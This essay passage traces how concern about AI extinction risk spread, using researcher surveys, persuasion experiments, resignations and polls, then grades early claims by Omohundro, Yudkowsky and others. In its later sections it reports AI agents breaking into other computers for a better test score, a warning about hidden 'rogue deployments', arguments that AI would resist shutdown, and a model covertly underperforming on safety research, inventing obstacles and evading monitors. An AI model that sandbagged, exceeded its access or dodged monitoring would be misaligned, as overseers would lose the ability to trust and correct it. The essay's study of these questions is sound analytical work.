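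Outside the laboratory, the view is best tested by looking at belief among people the donors never paid. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund came close to a natural test because it removed a large donor. Concern rose steeply over the next six months, which counts against the idea that donors simply buy belief. But the test was not clean, because Open Philanthropy kept giving money and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed.

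Coefficient Giving is spending about six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024, which is something like the reverse test. If grants spread the concern, it should grow fastest in the departments and countries that receive them. If evidence spreads it, the concern should grow at about the same rate among researchers with and without grants, and it should shrink if several years of well-controlled experiments show that models behave as their makers intend, however much the foundation spends.

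## What changed minds: argument, events or permission to speak

In 2015 a researcher who talked about AI causing human extinction could expect strange looks. Eight years later the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk. Arguments may have changed people's minds. If so, people who read the arguments should become more worried than similar people who don't, and stay more worried. Events may have changed their minds instead, in which case opinion should jump after impressive or alarming new systems appear, even among people who haven't read the arguments. Or researchers may have been worried all along but reluctant to say so. They would then have privately given high estimates of the risk years before they spoke publicly, and those estimates would have changed little once they did.

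More than one of these can be true, since what moved a government minister need not have moved a professor.

### Researchers' answers in confidence

AI Impacts, a small research group whose lead researcher is Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the main machine learning conferences, using almost the same questions each time. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google and both open letters all came between the 2022 survey and the next one, in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the results.

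| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who responded | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

AI catastrophe became a subject for governments in 2023, but the typical researcher's estimate of its likelihood did not change. If anything, high estimates became rarer. The share of survey respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent, and the mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 per cent. When asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, respondents gave nearly the same answers in both years. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave these outcomes at least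 a 10 per cent chance.

Events did change the forecasts of timing. The date in the last row moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen years over the next fourteen months. Answers to the main question about danger could not reflect this change, because respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point. A researcher could therefore keep the same 5 per cent estimate and still have a new reason to speak, since the disaster might now come within their career. Hinton gave a reason of this kind when he left Google.

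The size of the estimates supports the silence explanation. Researchers were already giving estimates of 5 per cent in 2016, when Krueger's colleagues treated the subject as slightly embarrassing. They also seem to have thought poorly of other people's fears. In a 2023 survey, 55 per cent of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, and 58 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. At least roughly one in eight must therefore have held both opinions. Many respondents were probably thinking of newspaper readers' concerns rather than their colleagues'. A proper test of pluralistic ignorance would ask researchers to guess one another's estimates and compare the guesses with the real ones.

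Taken literally, a 5 per cent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who believed that did not need a better argument to take the problem seriously. Grace and colleagues also showed respondents Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for rather than what you want. Of those who answered, 54 per cent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on. They also did not generally favour slower progress: 35 per cent said it would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 per cent said faster progress would.

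The majority seems to have neglected the risk more than misjudged it. Most researchers had already accepted a probability of catastrophe high enough to justify a great deal of work on it, but they continued with their own research. Whether 5 per cent was the right figure is a separate dispute. Yudkowsky would call it a gross underestimate and LeCun an overestimate, and no survey can settle which of them is right.

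Argument deserves some credit for a different change. The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 48 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023. Nearly all of the rise came by 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. The technical agendas circulated during those years, but AI also improved a great deal.

Grace's team ran a fourth survey in 2024, which should show whether estimates rose after researchers had time to absorb the shock of ChatGPT. In October 2025 Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results were coming soon, but none had appeared on the organization's blog by January 2026.

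### How far to trust the 5 per cent

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, so almost any answer could sound alarming. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions never specified how AI was supposed to cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts gets money from Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist funders.

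Dietterich's complaint applies to the main question but not to the direct questions about extinction, which mentioned only future AI and produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent. The answers to those questions were inconsistent, however. Respondents who considered extinction or disempowerment from AI in general gave a median of 5 per cent, while a separate group who considered only cases where people could not control the AI gave 10 per cent. The first risk includes the second, so the second can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the danger differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. People who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates.

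The 5 per cent figure is therefore best read as "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". This weakens the calculation of 400 million deaths, but it affects comparisons between years much less because the wording stayed the same.

The other standard objection is the low response rate. Only 15 per cent of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that unconcerned researchers had ignored it. Grace answers that the invitation gave the subject only as "the future of AI progress", that her team paid people to respond, and that about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her better reply is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines also had a median of 5 per cent,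 so the result was not due to worried enthusiasts being overrepresented.

In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues add that most groups responded at similar rates. Some people also ignore surveys for reasons that have little to do with the danger of AI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally does not answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She thought non-responses like hers might leave a survey with too many junior people, and she faulted AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics.

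Grace answers the charge about funders by saying that money for such work has been easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if the aim were to add bias to please a donor.

Even if every researcher who ignored the survey invitation thinks there is no danger, more than 1,500 published researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. That refutes the claim that no real expert took the danger seriously. And if non-response biased each survey by about the same amount, it could not have hidden a jump in concern between them.

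O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, dislike asking researchers for probabilities because this treats them as if they could see the future. In the summer of 2024 they emailed a survey to almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named problems of alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, and misinformation and job losses also ranked well above existential risk. Eighty-seven per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

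Grace puts this survey's response rate at 4 per cent, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues count everyone who started the questionnaire, as a share of everyone they contacted. The 4,260 responses they analysed are 4 per cent of the people contacted.

The two surveys are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. But the answers fit poorly with the simplest form of the silence explanation, in which scientists were hiding a fear that a signed statement could let them express. The respondents filled in a questionnaire with no colleague looking on, and hardly any brought up extinction. Many seem to have had an estimate they would give if asked but seldom thought about otherwise.

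How a survey defines catastrophe matters as much as openness. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025, and they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the list of risks included inequality and environmental harm. The results are therefore not directly comparable with those of Grace's surveys, though they sound far worse.

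### Experiments on persuasion

Scott Alexander, who had listed the worried researchers in 2015, tested a year later whether arguments could persuade his own readers. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes how he sorted them into five groups by the last digit of their birth dates. Four groups each read a different essay on the dangers of AI, and the fifth read a placebo essay about whether we live in a computer simulation. Alexander had decided beforehand that the main question would be how concerned readers were about AI risk, on a scale from 1 to 10.

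Concern rose by half a point on average. Each of the four essays raised it more than the placebo did, but none was reliably more effective than the others. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained among those who came back, though only 2,347 of the original 3,627 did. Concern rose by 0.8 points among readers who knew little about the subject, which was not reliably different from the average.

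Alexander's readers had chosen a blog that often covered AI, and only about 2 per cent of them had never heard of the debate. One commenter suspected that people were being polite, since they could tell what a well-liked blogger hoped to hear. Alexander had tried to limit this by not asking half of them for a score beforehand, so they had no earlier number to raise, but they could still have given a high score out of politeness.

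On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a questionnaire before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the change, because people chose among broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose by 6 points, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

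Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This is consistent with arguments working on people who have not heard them before, but the event was a poor test. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked a month later whether the changes had lasted. The speaker was also a co-author of the study.

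*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence, a concept central to Bostrom's case for AI risk, or had heard of it but knew nothing more. The less people knew about it, the more they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them.

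The link is weak, however. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. About 9 per cent of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in the field. They know the vocabulary and are worried, so they alone could produce much of the correlation. People may also learn the vocabulary because they are worried. In the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many had reached that view without knowing one of the main arguments for it.

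Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was by Russell, and another, the baseline, was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman machines. None of the passages changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. But only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large shift and would probably have missed an effect the size of Alexander's.

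An average shift of half a point out of ten is too small to explain how a fringe worry reached a government summit. But some of Alexander's readers moved by three points or more. Convincing one person like Jaan Tallinn, who was persuaded by Yudkowsky's posts, mattered more to this history than making a thousand people slightly more concerned. Arguments recruited the small number of people who then founded organisations, gave money and wrote research agendas. Arguments are a much less likely cause of the sudden spread of concern in 2023, because most of them were years old by then.

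### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky had predicted that no event would change minds either. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. When three real students sat together, five groups out of eight never reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. People don't want to look panicky, so they try to look calm while checking how the others react, and they all see calm faces.

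Yudkowsky thought that fire alarms work by creating common knowledge that nobody will lose face by leaving. Most alarms are false, so smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire, but it does not create that common knowledge. He argued that no advance in AI would create it either, so people waiting for an unmistakable sign would still be waiting, and reassuring one another, when it was too late.

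Grace (2021) replied that even real fire alarms don't work like this. She described a filmed rerun of the experiment in which an alarm rang as well, and the person sitting in the smoke among unconcerned actors still stayed put. She also mentioned a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. She thought that when alarms do help, it may be because they give a cautious person something to point to besides their own nerves. She expected concern about AI to build up through evidence, discussion and "brave people calling the problem early", rather than be released in a single moment. She thought this would happen more slowly than it should, but that it would be far from total paralysis.

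By June 2023 a scientist could say that AI might kill everyone and keep their reputation, a change Yudkowsky had thought no new system would bring about. ChatGPT was not the only cause. The extinction statement came six months after ChatGPT's release, and its organisers set out to create common knowledge by publishing a list of eminent names. Grace's account fits this better. Improved systems gave worried people something to point to, and Hinton and Bengio used some of their standing to make the concern respectable. But concern did not keep building afterwards, which fits her account less well.

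### Three resignations

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The next month his vice-president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By then ministers had mostly stopped talking about extinction, although they had been free to do so since 2023.

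Audiences for people who resigned from AI companies in protest show the same lull. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril" and got about 1 million. Seven months later, a post by Coxon, who had also resigned from Anthropic, passed 100 million. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's and notes that more senior people had given the same warning before. The quality of the argument can hardly explain the hundredfold difference between Sharma's audience and Coxon's.

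The wording may explain some of it. Leike had complained about a company's priorities, and Sharma's phrase could refer to almost anything, but Coxon named both companies and a date. According to Common Dreams, Coxon also wrote that many colleagues privately feared that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade", a claim those colleagues could confirm.

They did so within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said publicly that he put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave at least 10 per cent and called that "ridiculously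 high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates of about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or joint slowdown.

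More than a third of the researchers in the 2023 survey had given a probability at least as high as Hubinger's 10 per cent, though without his ten-year limit. His estimate was news because someone responsible for safety at a leading company had stated it under his own name. The employees' letter of July had probably made this easier. John Schulman, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), said he did so because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for companies to coordinate.

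Unlike Leike and Sharma, Coxon could also point to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models two months earlier. Readers no longer had to imagine an uncontrolled AI from first principles. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in a personal essay that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

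Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. Polls and trackers both show that Americans turned against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 64 per cent said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and more than 70 per cent opposed having one nearby. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Coxon wrote for a public that was already angry with AI companies, unlike the one Leike had written for.

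The backlash is a good explanation for why so many people wanted to read and share the post, but it doesn't explain well why Hubinger or Christiano endorsed it, since neither faced an electricity shortage. It also doesn't show whether readers came to believe anything new.

An availability cascade could have produced the same burst of attention by chance. A few large accounts may happen to share one post in its first hour, while an equally good post without that luck disappears. Nobody can rerun September 2026 to measure how much luck mattered. But a cascade could have worked alongside the other causes, because attention spreads faster among people who are already receptive, however it starts. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Politicians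 react to 100 million views as well as to arguments, and their reactions brought more coverage.

### Polls in the autumn of 2026

Polls from before September don't show much less fear than later ones, which suggests that the surge of attention didn't create it. In October 2025, in the middle of the lull, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults in the United States. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity, and 63 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control.

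Public First polled 2,064 American adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026, a few days after Coxon's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. The total, 63 per cent, is ten points above the earlier poll. But people can more easily agree that a risk is moderate than that the end of humanity is likely, so the two results do not show that belief rose. Coxon's audience was about a hundred times the size of Sharma's, but the polls show no comparable change in belief.

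Support for regulation also predated the resignation. The day after Coxon resigned, Common Dreams reported a poll in which 72 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans backed an AI bill by two progressive members of Congress. The pollsters must have done nearly all the interviews before anyone had read Coxon's post.

Most Americans, then, were like the researchers of 2016. They acknowledged the danger when a pollster asked but otherwise carried on as before. In the YouGov poll, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. About half of *Politico*'s respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26 per cent saw the warnings as marketing, so suspicion of marketing does not explain why people ignored them.

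Public opinion on what to do about AI depends on how pollsters ask. When *Politico* asked people to choose between pausing AI because it is already "good enough" and pressing on for its benefits, 48 per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent chose to press on. The pause led overall even though Trump was dismissing the danger, with support from 58 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44 per cent of Trump's voters. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

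Researchers may have moved further than the public on this point. In the 2023 survey, only 35 per cent of them thought slower progress would be better for humanity. In November, Sandle (2026) reported on a new survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The samples and questions differ, so part of the increase may not reflect a change of opinion. If the rest does, researchers who had accepted the danger for years were starting to think that somebody should act on it.

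## Which early claims have proved right

The researchers who wanted to slow AI down in 2026 had come to share the early dissenters' worry, but they did not have to accept everything the dissenters believed. Before 2015, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom made several separate claims about how AI would develop and why it would be dangerous. Matthews conceded that such people had been "right a lot", which allows for some serious errors.

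| Claim | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines could reach general ability within decades | Largely right, though several early dates were wrong |
| Capable systems tend to seek resources and resist interference, whatever their aim | Partly right: some do the first, and the evidence for the second is weaker |
| Intended aims are hard to instil | Right about reliability, too gloomy about what ordinary training could achieve |
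| Progress will come as a sudden leap from one small project | Wrong about the small project, and no such leap so far |
| AI will speed up AI research | Right, though nobody knows whether the process will run away |
| The outcome is catastrophe | Undecided |

### General ability within decades

In 1965, Good wrongly predicted that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. Four decades later, when Yudkowsky wrote *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), he could find no major works on the danger of AI to cite. By then he was more careful about dates, and argued that work on making human-level AI safe had to start early because nobody should count on a warning before it arrived.

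The general claim has held up well. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported that the model matched people on ARC-AGI-3, an independently run set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, declared the "AGI era" at the launch, but he was promoting a product, so the test result is better evidence. No AI yet does every job better and more cheaply than people, but one model can now fill in forms, analyse scientific data and check websites for faults.

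The claim that AI could reach general ability within decades stopped being unorthodox well before ChatGPT. The dissenters deserve credit for raising the possibility when few in the field would discuss it. But someone who ignored them and polled researchers in 2016 would also have expected general ability within decades.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro made the most concrete of the early predictions in March 2008, in a ten-minute talk at a workshop in Memphis. He said that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care, because it would try to stop people from turning it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

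Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. A chess-playing robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so by its own measure a shutdown is one of the worst possible outcomes. Extra computers and energy would let it play more or better chess, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. If someone changed its goal to playing checkers, it would play less chess, so it also has a reason to protect the goal. Omohundro expected this reasoning to apply to almost any goal because none of it depends on anything specific to chess.

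Omohundro also needed a reason to think that advanced systems would pursue their goals so consistently. He imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and fuel. He thought a system able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies to avoid this waste, and would end up maximising a single measure of success.

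The claim that advanced AI would maximise a single goal is the weakest part of the argument. Burden and colleagues point out that people, the most generally intelligent species we know of, don't obviously maximise anything. Companies also train their language models on human writing and then reward them for many different tasks, rather than writing a single explicit goal into them.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into other computers to get a better test result, which is very close to the behaviour Omohundro described. METR had already warned of a more serious risk. Its *Progress Report March–June 2026*, based on a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. METR did not report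 that any agents had done this.

Chess programs are a counterexample to Omohundro's argument if it is taken literally. They have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and none has resisted being switched off. They choose among moves on a board and do not represent the off switch or the person reaching for it. The argument therefore applies only to systems that can represent their own situation and act on the world outside the game. On that reading, resistance to being switched off should appear as systems gain those abilities, which fits the incident of 2026 well.

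The incident is weak evidence about resistance to shutdown, however, because the agents were seeking access and answers. Much of the evidence on shutdown comes from scenarios that researchers wrote to test for it, which have the weaknesses Summerfield and colleagues described. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, also states in its abstract that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". That qualification makes the claim more reasonable but harder to refute, since a defender can attribute any system's good behaviour to its design.

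### Tanks, smiles and alchemy

In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky explains why a system might end up with the wrong aim even if its makers know what they want. He describes army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had 200 photographs, half of them with tanks, and trained the network on 100. It sorted the other 100 perfectly, but did no better than chance in the army's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal, but the type of failure is real.

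In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and gestures, and then treat that happiness as their own reward. Yudkowsky answered that a network trained to do this might also count a tiny picture of a smiling face as happiness. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would look safe. Once it was powerful enough, it could fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Bostrom later called this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which a system achieves the stated aim in a way nobody wanted.

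One passage of the chapter proved partly right and partly wrong. Yudkowsky compared early enthusiasts for neural networks to alchemists, who expected gold without knowing what would produce it. He then warned that people might build AI by combining methods that worked, without deeply understanding the whole, and wrongly assume that the result would be friendly. Researchers did build today's models without understanding in detail how they work, but they used the neural networks whose early enthusiasts he had criticized.

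The worry about smiling faces has not held up well either. A current model easily tells a cartoon smile from a happy person, and it usually understands what people mean by a loosely worded request. In a discussion with Karnofsky, Amodei and others, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky doubted that any technique could turn a powerful system built of arbitrary parts into a friendly one, and he thought it too optimistic to count on this. A few years later Amodei helped to invent training with human feedback, which turns such a system into an assistant that mostly does what people ask. This falls well short of what Yudkowsky meant by friendly, but it works far better than his remarks suggested.

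"Mostly" still allows for the failures he feared. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the instructions described the work as research on making AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when they described it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

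OpenAI linked the drop to ethical doubts that the model expressed. Some of the tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitoring, and the company thought the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI could not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. A model with moral objections to its work is very different from a machine that covers the galaxy in smiling faces, but OpenAI had not intended to build a model that secretly does poor work.

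### A brain in a box

The dissenters' worst predictions were about how AI would arrive. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on their shared blog, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for his scenario, in which a small team has a few deep insights and writes a program that can rewrite itself. The program improves so quickly that it soon overtakes everyone else. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output might plausibly grow by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> in little more than a week.

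He had several reasons for thinking that a few insights could be enough. He thought human brains differed only slightly in design from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans do science. The human genome fits into less than a gigabyte. Natural selection is a simple process, but it produced the human mind. In the 2006 chapter, he had also compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each split atom released neutrons that split others. The reaction died out when each split caused fewer than one further split on average, and grew by itself when that average passed one.

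Suppose each improvement to an AI leads on average to *k* further improvements. If *k* is less than one, the total from one initial improvement is 1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − *k*). At Yudkowsky's example of 0.9994, that is about 1,700 improvements, after which progress stops. At 1.0006, the total grows without limit. The builders might hardly notice *k* rising from 0.9994 to 1.0006, so steady work could end in a sudden leap. The argument shows that a leap is possible, but not that *k* will exceed one or that a small team will get there first.

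Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated content, which today would mean data, and this was closer to what happened. Advances came from several large companies with enormous computers. Progress has been fast, but it has come in many visible steps. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs for it. For models released in 2024 and 2025, that length doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Before that, it had doubled every seven months.

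Yudkowsky's mistake about hardware also made the problem look harder to govern than it is. He granted that faster computers would make AI easier to build without understanding it. But he argued that only missing knowledge kept people from building dangerous AI, and that they would not need large, visible installations like those that enrich uranium. He called regulation of supercomputers "a proposal of dubious benefit" because laptops would eventually be as powerful as the supercomputers of the day. By 2026 AI depended on data centres so conspicuous that their neighbours were organising to stop them. In 2023 Yudkowsky asked governments to shut down all large training runs, a plan that could only work because training needed the kind of installations he had thought unnecessary.

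Hanson was wrong about some things too. He spoke favourably of Cyc, a long-running project to type common knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. He also expected AI to need many specialised modules, but one defender of Yudkowsky points out that deep learning has favoured general designs instead. A few dozen lines of code can define such a design, and the same design, trained on enough data, has taken over one specialised field after another.

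Yudkowsky's supporters can also say that the sudden leap in AI capability is still to come. In a discussion in 2021, he said he expected the economy to go on growing at about 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly died. Steady progress so far does not refute that forecast. But this defence applies only to the leap, and not to the idea that a small team in a basement would build the AI, because companies that spend billions have already beaten such teams.

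### AI that speeds up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that help build better machines. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from his proposal in explaining the purpose of their institute. The best current evidence on that proposal comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on its models, computing power and employees, and interviewed about 15 people there.

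Using an index that combines many tests, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that other ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies.

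METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. If the pace has doubled, that help now adds about ten months of progress, measured at the old pace, to each year of work. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. People can invent a better kind of model without AI doing any of the research, so not every acceleration is a sign of Good's process.

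Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment for the work and was free to report its main conclusions and to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence.

Despite these doubts, the dissenters correctly predicted, decades in advance, that AI would speed up its own development. A doubled pace could be the start of runaway acceleration or a single gain that levels off, and *k* could be above or below one. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

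### Garfinkel's list

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) lists bad forecasts by Yudkowsky. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, takes the danger of misaligned AI very seriously. He wrote the list because Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought people were giving that estimate too much weight.

| When | What Yudkowsky forecast or argued | What came of it |
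|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology able to destroy the planet would probably arrive by 2010 | It did not |
| 2001 | His small team would build an AI that surpassed people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not |
| 2001 | Flare, a new programming language, would solve problems that no other language realistically could | Nothing significant |
| 2008 | A small project with little computing power would suddenly overtake the world | Very likely wrong, in Garfinkel's view |
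| Early 2010s | The chance of doom was around 50 per cent | Undecided, but Garfinkel thinks the arguments had large gaps |
| Mid-2010s | Theorems about consistent preferences show that advanced AI will be dangerous | In dispute |

Garfinkel himself called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would later want to correct something. After a long discussion with readers, he explained that he had chosen the examples that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. He also said he might drop the last one, because some readers had shown him a more favourable interpretation.

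The list therefore proves that Yudkowsky made some confident forecasts that were badly wrong, but it cannot show how often he did so. Someone would have to collect all his forecasts from a period, or a random sample of them, and judge each by the same standard to find that out.

Several readers thought it unfair to cite Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast, which he made when he was about 20. He has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002. One reader compared citing the forecast to digging up a high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that few students decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to deal with it. He also thought that early belief closely resembled Yudkowsky's present one. Garfinkel is right that the forecast is relevant, but so is Yudkowsky's later change of mind about AI, which shows that he could give up a belief on which he had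 built his career.

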